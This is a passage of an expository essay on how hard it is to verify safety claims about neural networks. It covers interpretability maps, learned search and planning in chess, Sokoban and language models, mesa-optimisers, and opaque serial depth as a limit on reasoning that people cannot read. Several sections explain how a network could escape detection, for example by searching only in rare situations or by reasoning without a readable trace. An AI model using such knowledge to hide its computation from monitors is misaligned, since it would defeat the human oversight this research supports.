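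The map constructed in the proof effectively contains a lookup table. Because there are far more real numbers than inputs, each of the map's new coordinates can encode all the information in a layer's state, which is enough to work out any variable in the algorithm. A swap mixes coordinates from different runs, usually producing a combination that never occurs when the network runs normally. The map has to turn this combination back into activations, but nothing determines which ones, so the map can be defined to use activations from which the network outputs the algorithm's answer. There are always enough unused activations to do this. The map therefore determines what each swap does, and the network contributes little beyond keeping its inputs distinct and being able to produce every output.

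The theorem's assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with random weights almost surely keep their inputs distinct. They also found no collisions among 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network. The assumption about outputs can fail in theory for language models with large vocabularies, though it seems to hold in practice. Geiger and colleagues regard the theorem as a stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's, because it holds even under the causal requirements that were supposed to rule those arguments out.

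### How much of this happens in practice

A map can exist even if nobody can find it, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn maps from data. They compared a map that leaves the neurons unchanged, linear rotations, and non-linear maps made from small reversible neural networks. They tested each map on swaps they had not used to fit it.

A network with three hidden layers solved the hierarchical equality task more than 99 percent of the time. With linear maps, its match to the algorithm that compares both pairs became much worse in the third layer. A researcher might have concluded that the network no longer kept the two comparisons separate by that layer. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps also reached over 80 percent accuracy on an untrained network with random weights.

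Sutter and colleagues then used four of the Pythia language models, with between 31 million and 410 million weights. The task, indirect object identification, is to complete a sentence that introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and ends "Kristi gave it to". The right answer is Juana. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was introduced first or second. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million weights learned the task, but Sutter and colleagues found non-linear maps that matched the algorithm to all four models. With random weights, the match was perfect at every size. After training, it was worse for the two smaller models, possibly because their activations had become harder to tell apart. Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment on five other training runs of the largest model and usually found a good match, but in one run they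 found none even after the model had learned the task.

The experiments go beyond the theorem by including these random networks, which it does not cover because it assumes that the network solves the task. But they fall short of it on one of the algorithms for hierarchical equality, which copies the first input and then computes the answer in a single step. No map got much above 50 percent on this algorithm, the level of guessing. Sutter and colleagues think that their maps were too small. The same kind of map reached over 99 percent on a training set of 1,000 swaps, but no more than 55 percent on one of 1.28 million.

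### Several explanations for one network

The problem also arises with very simple maps. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, used maps that only sort a neuron's activations into 0s and 1s, and networks small enough to check exhaustively. One of these networks had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR.

The researchers first looked for circuits, parts of the network that give the right outputs when everything else is removed. They found 85, and could interpret the neurons of each circuit as logic gates in about 536 ways on average, for a total of 45,543 explanations. They then started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' variables. Both algorithms matched perfectly, in 159 ways altogether. These totals exclude explanations that differ only in swapping the labels 0 and 1, but they count the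 same algorithm in different places in the network as separate explanations, so the number of distinct algorithms is smaller.

When Méloux and colleagues increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 if they started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 if they started with algorithms. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced the number, but only up to four gates. They could not list every explanation of a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, but they found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

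All these networks are tiny, and most have more neurons than their tasks require, so the counts are weak evidence about how many explanations a language model has. But language models have redundancy too, and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) cites earlier work in which backup components took over when researchers disabled the main ones. The paper examines whether explanations are unique in language models from three families. Nobody could list every explanation of such a model, so it tests every subset of a chosen group of neurons instead.

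### What this means for saying that an algorithm is absent

A network runs algorithm A if at least one admissible map matches it to A, so showing that it does not run A requires ruling out every admissible map. Admitting more maps therefore makes it easier to show that a network runs A and harder to show that it does not. If all maps are admissible, every network that meets the theorem's assumptions runs A.

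Suppose the vault's owners want to show that their network does not choose commands by comparing predicted footage. They can write a search algorithm that does choose this way and a table of reflexes, both of which give the same commands as the network. If every map is allowed and both algorithms fit into the network, the network counts as running both, and so would a network that used only reflexes. "This network does not run the search algorithm" would be false whether the network searched or used only reflexes, so it could not distinguish a dangerous network from a safe one. To be informative, the claim has to specify which maps are allowed, for example "no linear map of a single layer matches this network to the search algorithm on more than 60 percent of swaps".

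Some absence claims don't depend on the choice of map. If an algorithm gives different outputs from the network, running both is enough to rule it out. If an algorithm has more sequential steps than the network has layers, no map that keeps the steps in order can fit it into the network. This is why circuit depth can limit what a network does without reference to a map.

Even with a fixed set of maps, failing to find one that matches is weak evidence that an algorithm is absent. The algorithm that copies its first input looked absent from Sutter and colleagues' network, but it matched perfectly on the small training set. They concluded that the network contained the information but their maps could not extract it. Gradient descent can also miss a matching map that is in the set. Proving that an algorithm is absent would require an argument that covers every map in the set, like the check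 of all three ways to group the device's voltages.

Finding a harmless algorithm that matches the network does not show that the network is safe. Even if the owners find that a table of reflexes matches it perfectly, the search algorithm might match it perfectly too, just as both XOR algorithms perfectly matched Méloux and colleagues' network.

### Which maps to admit

Geiger and colleagues accept any reversible map as sufficient for implementation, because an experimenter can use even a strange one to control the network in the way the algorithm describes. They look for restrictions when they ask which implementations explain anything. Accepting any reversible map is reasonable for someone who wants to steer a network, but it makes most absence claims false, so anyone who wants to use such claims needs to restrict which maps count. One option is to allow only maps that are consistent with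 what the network's states represent, but mechanism-level claims would then depend on content, which they are meant to avoid.

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. This makes sense because each neuron starts by taking a weighted sum of the previous layer, so the next layer can immediately use any variable that a linear map can recover. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) goes further and allows only linear maps that never lengthen a vector. This would stop a map from amplifying a weak signal until it looked like a variable, and like the first restriction, it applies regardless of what the variable represents.

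But networks can also use information that is encoded non-linearly. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences by storing each symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's place in the sequence in the vector's magnitude. They say that nobody has yet found a causal variable encoded non-linearly in a large pretrained language model. Sutter and colleagues think there is strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and mention language models that arrange numbers along a helix. If they are right, an absence claim limited to linear maps could be true of a network that contains the dangerous algorithm.

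Linear maps can also produce spurious matches. *Parasite Features* (2026) reports that some combine causally unrelated features into an imitation of the variable the researcher is looking for. With a more flexible map, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. For an absence claim, a spurious match is a false alarm, which is less serious than missing a real mechanism. But unrestricted maps would produce an alarm for nearly every network.

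A penalty on complexity is more flexible, because it allows non-linear maps but gives less weight to matches that need complicated ones. Results from the Pythia model with 410 million weights give some support to this approach. An eight-layer non-linear map matched the algorithm almost perfectly throughout training, even when the weights were still random. Maps with one or two layers did so only later, and linear maps came close only once the model was fully trained. A match therefore required a less complex map as the model learned the task, and we can measure that complexity without interpreting the activations.

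It is hard to decide how heavily to penalize a map for complexity. Sutter and colleagues say that there is no principled way to trade accuracy against complexity, and that researchers who study probes argued over the same trade-off without resolving it. Méloux and colleagues add that simplicity could not single out one explanation in their networks. This objection matters less here, because a claim that an algorithm is absent needs a cut-off for complexity but not a unique explanation. The cut-off could admit only maps too simple to find the algorithm in networks with random weights. That is still a convention, but other people can repeat the test and get the same answer.

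The last proposal is to accept only maps that still work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues fitted maps to the Pythia model with one set of names and tested them with another. The maps no longer matched the algorithm to the random network, but for the trained model the non-linear match remained perfect and the linear one was reasonably good. This was the clearest difference between the two networks in their experiments, but it depended on the choice of new inputs. Maps for random networks had worked on new sentences that reused the old names.

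Choosing the new inputs can require input-output labels. To extend hierarchical equality from pictures of faces to arrows, someone has to decide that two upward arrows are "the same" in the relevant way. To test a map on new names, someone has to recognise a name. Neither decision involves the network's internal states, and both kinds would usually be easy for a vault with labelled wires. Requiring a map to generalise creates a different risk for the vault's owners. A network might compare predicted footage only during a burglary and rely on reflexes the rest of the time. A map that captured the comparison would then fail on ordinary readings, so a rule requiring it to succeed on them would exclude it.

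## No internal search over distant outcomes

The vault owners claim that their network does not search, meaning that it does not choose commands by comparing predicted footage. Search matters for safety because it can produce an action that training never tested. Suppose the owners install a camera on a motorised mount. A network that searches over commands could immediately find that pointing the camera at a photograph of the diamond gives good footage. A network that only stores responses to past situations might do something odd with the mount, but it could not work out that plan.

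### The parts of the claim

The definition of internal search needs all four of its parts (generating options, predicting their results, scoring them and selecting one), because harmless systems have some of them. A language model scores every possible next token, and software often picks the highest-scoring one, but this need not involve predicting any results. A weather model predicts results without comparing any options.

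The claim also has a horizon, which is how far ahead the predicted results lie. Under the claim, the vault network can compare what two commands will do to a door in the next second, but not what they will do to the footage next week. The horizon must be measured in time, not in computational steps, because a network could predict in one step that sending an invoice will bring in money next month.

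The usual source for the idea is *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which calls a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". Training is an optimiser because it searches through possible weights. If training produces a network that is also an optimiser, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimiser. This definition of an optimiser is broader than the one used here, because it does not require the system to predict results or specify how far ahead the system must look.

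Hubinger and colleagues stress that whether a system is an optimiser depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it does not search for ways to do so. A program that plays perfect tic-tac-toe from a short list of rules does not search either. Another program could play the same moves by working through every possible continuation, and nobody could tell from the games which program was searching.

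Training may be more likely to produce search, rather than stored rules, when the task is more varied. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which training has a fixed amount of optimisation, measured in bits, and every situation needs a completely different policy. Suppose the total is 1,000 bits, and building a search procedure that contributes 10 bits in each situation uses 200 of them. With 10 situations, each gets 100 bits without search and 80 + 10 = 90 with it. With 100 situations, each gets 10 bits without search and 8 + 10 = 18 with it. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions, but it gives a reason to expect more search in general-purpose systems than in narrow ones.

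In "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), Hubinger et al. admit that "optimizer" has no general and precise definition, which makes it hard to say whether a given network is one. At the time, they knew of no clear example of a network that had become an optimizer without being designed as one. Researchers have since looked for examples in networks that play games.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

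Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a programmed tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network alone. The network takes in one position and gives a probability for every legal move in a single forward pass. It has 15 layers and 109 million weights, and its rating on the chess website Lichess is above 2,600 without the tree search.

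Leela keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues guessed that if it computed a later move, it would store information about that move in the activations for the square where the piece would land. To test this, they selected about 22,500 puzzles, from a set of 900,000, that Leela solved and a smaller version of it did not. For each puzzle, they altered the board slightly in a way that had a large effect on Leela's choice of move but little effect on the smaller network's. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced the activations for one square, in one layer, with those from the altered board.

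One important square was the landing square of the player's second move, after the opponent's reply. Overwriting it in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability from 50 percent to 13 percent. As a control, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among the 61 squares that had no obvious reason to matter, and these effects averaged 0.55.

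They also found a component that often carries information from this later square back to the square where the first move lands. Setting one of its connections to zero, out of about 1.5 million such connections in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A simple probe predicted the player's second move with 92 percent accuracy in positions where Leela finds a single best line of play.

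This is strong evidence that the network uses information about a later move to choose the current one. It is weaker evidence of search, because all three tests follow the best line of play and do not show the network comparing that line with another. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) comes closer to showing such a comparison. It reports that Leela processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several possible sequences, though the extent of this varies greatly between positions.

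*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) reports that Leela's learned priors, its preferences for some kinds of move, can override its look-ahead. A network can therefore contain a mechanism for looking ahead and still play as if it had none, so short-sighted behaviour is poor evidence that the mechanism is absent.

### Plans in a puzzle-solving network

The clearest case of learned planning is in Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes around a walled grid onto four targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of how boxes move. The network carries activations over from one move to the next and runs its three layers three times before each move.

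Bush and colleagues say that a system plans if it forms sequences of possible actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. This is close to the definition of internal search. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. Their smallest probes each had 160 parameters and used the activations for only one square. The same kind of probe did far worse when trained on the board itself, which suggests that the network had computed the pushes and that the probes were not solving the puzzle themselves.

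The decoded pushes usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. In one example, the plan first used a short route that turned out to be impossible, then changed to a longer one. Bush and colleagues could also change the network's plan by altering the activations that the probes had identified. They compare the network's method to a search that works forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time.

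In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) explained much of how a network of the same design does this. Its activations form 96 channels, each a grid with one value per square. The researchers identified 59 as path channels, most of which correspond to a direction. A high value on a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will later go right. When they erased what the path channels carried over from earlier steps, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6 percent. Erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. The difference is not just due to the number of channels, because erasing 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3 percent.

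The network starts short pieces of path next to boxes and targets, and its weights repeatedly extend each piece by a square or so. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which travel back along a path and erase it. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues tested this suppression on a puzzle with two equally good routes. When they removed the weights connecting the "down" and "right" channels, both routes stayed active.

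Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, with the strength of a path's activation serving as something like a score. Activation strength does not reflect a path's length, even though training penalised the network for every step. Shorter paths usually win because their two ends meet sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make the network take the longer of two routes. A critic could accept every measurement and still say that the network has no objective function, only a race between paths, but that would be a disagreement about what counts as a score. For safety purposes I would count this network as searching, because it develops alternatives, drops the ones that fail and acts on the one that remains.

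### Planned words in language models

Language models produce one token at a time, but they may select a later word before they reach it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it". Representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model had written any of the second line. The model normally ended that line with "rabbit", but when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" representation, it wrote a line ending with "habit".

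Nainani and colleagues turned this into a general test. A feature, which here means a direction in the activations that another network has isolated, counts as planning for a later word if it passes two checks:

- The feature promotes that word when researchers translate it directly into token scores.
- Suppressing the feature early on changes the next token and at least one token in between, and removes the later word from the output.

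If the feature affects the word only immediately before the model writes it, they call this improvisation. They tested Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google, which finished the same couplet with "habit". No feature passed both checks, so the model seems to have improvised the rhyme.

They also tested it on 60 programming tasks that it could solve. In one, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. As it was about to write a comma, a feature was already promoting the "1" that it would write eight tokens later. When they suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead and failed the task. They classified 13 tasks as planning and 11 as improvisation, and left the other 36 unclassified. Some cases were unclear because the later word was already in the prompt, or because suppressing the feature produced nonsense.

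These results show that a model can commit to a word in advance, which is only part of search. A feature for "1" could affect the comma through a stored association between sorting and a common piece of code, without the model comparing any alternatives. The couplet has two candidate words, but the experiment as described does not show how the model chose between them. The words are also only a few tokens ahead, and a word in a line of code is not the kind of distant outcome that matters for the vault.

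*Internal Planning in Language Models* (Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues, 2025) measured horizon and branching without looking for particular features. The researchers compressed a small model's activations into short codes and calculated how much information the codes from the prompt gave about the codes from later tokens. On sentences from an artificial grammar, this information fell to about a fifth of its starting level by the tenth token. When the model had to find a path through a graph, the information stayed high, and the prompt revealed more about the second intermediate node than about the first. This might mean the model works backwards from the goal node.

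Each graph had two correct paths and a decoy, with no intermediate nodes in common. When a model trained in the standard way took one correct path, its activations on the prompt held 7.6 times as much information about the other correct path as about the decoy. The ratio was only 1.45 on longer paths. This suggests the model holds information about correct paths it does not take, but not that it scores them. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues say they do not treat the measure as a direct measure of planning.

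### Why absence is harder to show

Each of these studies began with a guess about what search would look like. Jenner and colleagues looked for information about future moves on the squares where those moves would land, although it could have been anywhere in the network. They excluded puzzles that Leela got wrong, because it might have been looking ahead along some other line, and they would not have known which one to look for. Excluding those puzzles was reasonable for showing that look-ahead exists, but showing that it does not exist would require checking them too.

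A probe can also miss much of a mechanism. Taufeeque and colleagues could change the Sokoban network's action 53.2 percent of the time by altering the channels for the player's own movement, compared with 20.7 percent using an earlier probe for the same thing. They inspected all 96 channels and could not interpret 21 of them. Larger networks are much harder to inspect completely. Nainani and colleagues estimate that testing every feature in Gemma-2-2B at every position in a single 100-token prompt would take about four million tests.

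Search can also be approximate or spread out over time. The Sokoban network builds its plans over several moves, so a researcher who examined a single pass through its layers would see only a fragment of the planning. A test for a list of finished plans with scores would have found nothing, because no part of the network contains such a list.

Results on some inputs may not hold for others. Gemma-2-2B switched between planning and improvisation on similar tasks, and even from one token to the next. If the vault's owners had a perfect detector, they would need about 300,000 random readings with no detection to be 95 percent confident that their network searches on no more than one reading in 100,000. That result would not cover readings chosen by a thief. As with other claims that an algorithm is absent, it would also apply only to the admissible maps that the detector covers.

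### How far a few layers can look ahead

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) prove that, for at least one kind of problem, a network can look more steps ahead than it has layers. The task is to find a path through a graph by depth-first search, with the graph's edges listed in the prompt. The searcher keeps moving to unvisited nodes and goes back a node whenever it runs out of them.

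They show that a transformer with k layers, where k is at least 3, can look ahead with a horizon of

L = 1 + 2^(k−3).

Before each move, the transformer checks whether any unvisited neighbour is within L − 1 steps of the target. If so, it moves to one; otherwise, it continues the ordinary search. Three layers give a horizon of 2, five layers give 5, and ten layers give 129.

The horizon grows this quickly because each layer can double the range instead of extending it by one edge. Once a layer has recorded which nodes are within r steps of each node, the next layer can combine those records to find all nodes within 2r steps. Seven doublings extend the range from 1 step to 128.

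Ma and Sojoudi chose the weights for the deeper networks by hand, so the result is about what a transformer could do. Their proof that training can produce the search covers only a two-layer network without the extra look-ahead, with the first layer fixed and carefully designed training examples. The construction also needs a wider network for larger graphs, and the check establishes only whether a neighbour is close enough to the target, not which neighbour is closest. Real planning problems rarely come with a complete list of edges.

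Even so, the result weakens one argument that a network does no such search. A network with only ten layers cannot run an algorithm that takes 128 steps in sequence, but it might get the same answer with a different algorithm that doubles the number of steps covered at each layer. Any limit on planning within one forward pass that is inferred from the network's depth therefore has to account for such shortcuts.

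### Whether competence requires search

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent that is good enough at a wide range of multi-step goals must have learned a predictive model of its environment, and that the agent's choices alone are enough to recover this model. The theorem might seem to imply that every capable system must search over distant outcomes. If that were so, a claim that a system does no such search would be true only of systems that are not very useful.

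The environment has a finite number of states, the agent can see which state it is in, and each action leads to a new state with a fixed probability. A goal is a sequence of up to n stages, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has failure rate δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P is the true probability that an action leads from one state to another, the recovered estimate P̂ satisfies

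|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and goals of up to 101 stages, the error is at most about 0.075. With P = 0.01, the error can be as large as about 0.015, which is more than P, so the agent need not have learned much about rare events.

The proof works by giving the agent choices between goals. Suppose pressing a switch opens a door some fraction of the time. An experimenter could have the agent choose between "the door opens at most r times in n presses" and "the door opens more than r times", and signal its choice with its first action. A competent agent picks the more likely goal, so the value of r at which its choice changes reveals roughly how often the switch works.

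Richens and colleagues tested a version of this method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and they improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that cannot see the whole state of their environment.

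But an agent can have a world model without doing any search. Suppose an agent chose its actions from a table that lists the best action for every situation and every goal. It would meet the theorem's conditions, and an experimenter could recover a world model from its choices, but the agent would only look up entries. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan. This is a weak but not unusual sense of "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term is still ambiguous and that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a model of the world.

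No real agent could use such a table for long goals, because even 20 states give more than 10 trillion sequences of ten target states. A network that handles them all has to work out its actions somehow, which it could do by search or by a set of general rules that happen to work well. Hubinger and colleagues give reasons to expect search, since a search procedure can encode a complicated policy compactly, but their argument about what training favours is informal.

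The theorem rules out the stronger claim that a network is competent at many long tasks but its choices contain no information about what actions lead to. Engineers can claim that a network's choices contain no such information only if the network pursues immediate results, because Richens and colleagues also prove that the choices of an agent that is optimal for next-step goals need not reveal anything about the environment's probabilities. For a more capable network, they would have to show that nothing in it uses the information to compare options.

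### Search in written reasoning and tool calls

A system can also search even if no single forward pass does. In Ma and Sojoudi's two-layer network, each pass picks only the next node, either an unvisited neighbour or the node it came from. The search as a whole takes place in the text, which records where the network has been. A claim that no forward pass looks more than one step ahead would be true of this network, even though the system can explore an entire graph.

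Tools can also supply the missing parts. A language model might write three plans for guarding the vault, send each to a simulator that predicts the next month and perhaps scores the result, and choose the plan with the best result. Because the simulator makes the predictions, no state inside the model has to match next month's footage. Similarly, in the full Leela engine, a programmed tree search does much of the looking ahead.

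A claim that a system does not search over distant outcomes has to cover the whole system, including the text the model writes for itself and the tools it can call. The text and tools are in some ways easier to check than the network's internal computation, because people can read the text, log the calls and remove a simulator. But the text may leave out some of the computation behind it, and an ordinary tool can be enough for a search, since a model that can run code can write its own simulator.

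### Replacing "result" and "score"

The definition of internal search does not refer to what a network wants, but several of its terms still depend on what internal states represent. An "option" is a state that represents an action the network might take. A "result" represents what would happen if the network took that action, and a "score" represents how good that would be. "Distant" describes when the outcome would occur, not when the network computes the result.

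A purely structural definition would drop these words. For example, a network could count as searching if it

- computes two or more states by applying the same function at least k times along separate branches,
- turns each state into a number with another shared function, and
- gives the output that belongs to the branch with the highest number.

Researchers could test this by changing the numbers and checking whether the output changes to match. They would not need to say what the states are about.

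This definition includes networks that do not predict anything. Suppose a network cleans up the images from ten cameras by applying the same filter to each eight times, rates each image for movement and reports the camera with the highest rating. It meets all three conditions with k = 8. The definition also leaves out networks it should cover. The Sokoban network has no separate number for each finished path, and in Ma and Sojoudi's construction seven rounds of doubling cover 128 steps, so k is a poor measure of how far ahead a network looks.

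A better substitute would connect the states to later inputs. The vault's owners could require each branch's state to match, under an admissible map, the footage that would arrive a week after the corresponding command. They could check this in a simulator by running the commands the network did not choose. "Footage" and "command" only label the network's inputs and outputs. This version excludes the camera filter and measures the horizon in days. It also replaces "score" with any quantity that depends on the matching state and changes the choice of command.

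The test can miss a search that uses wrong predictions. Suppose the network compares forecasts of the footage, but its forecasts for burglaries are badly off because its training included none. Its states would then not match the footage that any command would produce, so the test would find no search. We would naturally say that the network predicted the footage wrongly, but a state can be wrong only if it is about something. A statistical match cannot be wrong in this way, so the substitute loses part of what "result" meant.

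The owners could partly repair this by finding the map on ordinary readings, where the forecasts are accurate, and using the same map during staged burglaries. Whatever the map decoded during a burglary would count as a predicted result, whether or not it came true. They could also alter the decoded states and check that the commands change in the same way under both conditions. This would detect a network that uses one mechanism throughout and forecasts badly during burglaries, but not a network that begins to search only when a burglary starts.

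## Limits on reasoning that leaves no readable trace

Engineers could limit how much computation the network can do before it produces something people can read, rather than try to detect a search that may begin only during a burglary. The network's design sets this limit, so it holds on every input, including those a thief chooses.

A language model that needs more steps than one forward pass allows has to write down an intermediate result and read it back, and people can read it too. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind quantify this limit in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest chain of computation between readable steps.

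### Counting steps in a circuit

A circuit is a diagram of a calculation. Numbers enter on wires, gates operate on them, and no wire leads back to an earlier gate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues allow two kinds of gate. One combines two numbers by an operation such as addition, multiplication or taking the larger. The other applies a function to a single number. This function may have several pieces, but each must be analytic, meaning that a power series can describe it. All numbers have the same fixed precision.

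The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output. Gates that work in parallel do not increase it. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs and then add the two sums. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

Many circuits compute the same function, and the definition uses the shallowest. For a network with S weights that computes the function f,

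Depth(f) = the minimum, over circuits of size polynomial in S, of the longest path in the circuit.

"Polynomial in S" means the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of S. Without this condition, a circuit could be a lookup table that lists the right output for every possible input. Such a table needs an enormous number of gates but has few steps, so even a very long calculation could count as shallow.

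Finding the shallowest circuit for a large network is probably infeasible, but a safety claim needs only an upper bound on that circuit's depth. Any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound, including the one formed by the network's own layers.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each neuron multiplies the input by a weight (1 step) and replaces a negative result with 0 (1 step), which makes 2.
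- In the second, each neuron multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds the products (2 steps) and replaces a negative result with 0 (1 step), which makes 4.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), which makes 3.

The longest path has 2 + 4 + 3 = 9 steps, so the depth is at most 9. The true depth is 1, because the network's output depends on a single number, its graph consists of straight pieces, and the rules allow any such function as one gate. That shortcut disappears when a network has many inputs, but the example shows how far an upper bound can be from the real value.

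To apply the measure to a language model, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat a whole answer as one circuit. It contains a copy of the network for every token, with the outputs of each copy connected to the inputs of later ones. They mark some nodes as readable and measure only the stretches of computation between them. If every token is readable, the longest stretch is a single forward pass, so writing thousands of tokens of reasoning adds very little opaque depth.

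### Real models and other designs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models from Google. The bounds are 4,490 steps for the model with 1 billion weights, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. In the smallest model, 22 layers take 169 steps each, and four layers that look back over the whole text take 181 each. Reading in a token and producing the next one adds 48. Most of these steps are sums over long lists of numbers. They also published a program that calculates a bound in seconds. Its bounds are about 28 percent higher than those calculated by hand, but it needs only a network's design, so engineers can run it before training.

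A network's design matters much more than its size. In this table, L is the number of layers, D is how many numbers represent each token inside the network, T is the number of tokens, and R is the number of reasoning steps. The formulas leave out constant factors.

| Design | What passes on unread | Growth of opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | Activations within one forward pass | L × (log T + log D) |
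| Recurrent network | A hidden state, from each token to the next | (L + T) × log D |
| Latent reasoning | Whole activation vectors, in place of written steps | R × L × (log T + log D) |
| Unreadable long-term memory | Stored activations, from one use to the next | No limit in these terms |

If the smallest Gemma 3 model reasoned in activation vectors for 1,000 steps, its bound would rise from 4,490 to about 4.5 million. A vault network that stored its activations after each sensor reading and used them at the next would have no fixed bound. The Sokoban network carries activations from move to move in this way.

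The depth of standard transformers is growing slowly by comparison. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, written at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) use a slightly different measure and find no open-weight model with written reasoning that scores above 17,000. They estimate that the depth of standard transformers will double every three to four years if current trends continue.

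### Why the measure needs no map

Circuit depth is a property of the function from inputs to outputs. A limit on it therefore doesn't depend on which maps from internal states are admissible, unlike a claim that some algorithm is absent. Two networks that give the same output on every input have the same depth under the same size limit, whatever happens inside them. There is also no need to decide what counts as a layer.

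The depth bound still depends on some conventions. Sheffield and colleagues allow any function of two 32-bit numbers as a gate and cap the circuit at 10²⁶ gates. Under these rules, and with some tighter packing, the bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model is 1,954 instead of 4,490. The network is the same in both cases, so a depth figure means little without the rules used to calculate it.

Depth also doesn't measure how much each step does. The open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro has an unusually high depth under Redwood's rules, largely because every layer repeats a small normalisation many times. These repetitions account for 12,200 steps along the deepest path. Each one works on only 16 numbers and uses no learned weights, so it could hardly contain a plan. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition.

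A more basic drawback of measuring the function is that a network might reason through thousands of steps and still be assigned a low depth, if some shallow circuit would give the same outputs. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that, for practical decisions, experts might count only "natural" or "reasonable" circuits, but this would again require choosing which descriptions to allow. The problem mostly doesn't affect the Gemma 3 bounds, because they follow the network's own sequence of operations. It matters more for designs such as Mamba, which normally passes a hidden state from each token to the next. A mathematically equivalent calculation can handle all the tokens in parallel, so Sheffield and colleagues give Mamba only a moderately higher depth than a comparable transformer.

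### Why shallow networks should struggle to plan

Limiting depth is useful only if dangerous reasoning needs many steps in sequence. Complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, offers some support for this premise. Certain problems can be solved in polynomial time but seem hard to split into parts that run in parallel. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 paper by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis for one example, planning in a Markov decision process. Such a process is a set of states in which each action leads to new states with known probabilities, and planning means choosing the actions that give the best total reward. If widely believed conjectures are true, no circuit of reasonable size can solve every such planning problem in a number of steps that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size.

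Nobody has proved those conjectures. Even if they are true, they concern how depth must grow as problems get larger, so the vault's owners cannot use them to determine whether 4,490 steps are enough to plan around their particular cameras. Some kinds of planning also have shortcuts, such as the doubling in Ma and Sojoudi's graph search. A network also need not work out a plan from scratch if training has already stored much of it in the weights.

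Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, has asked specialists in circuit complexity about this kind of argument. The essay *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes his summary of their view so far, that a bound on depth has to be very low to achieve much. The essay also reports experiments on how long a task models can complete without written reasoning, measured by the time a person would need. Doubling that length required only about 1.3 times as many layers, although the essay warns that the experiments had several confounders. A depth bound is therefore better evidence against long, general planning than against a short plan for a familiar situation.

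### One model with two depths

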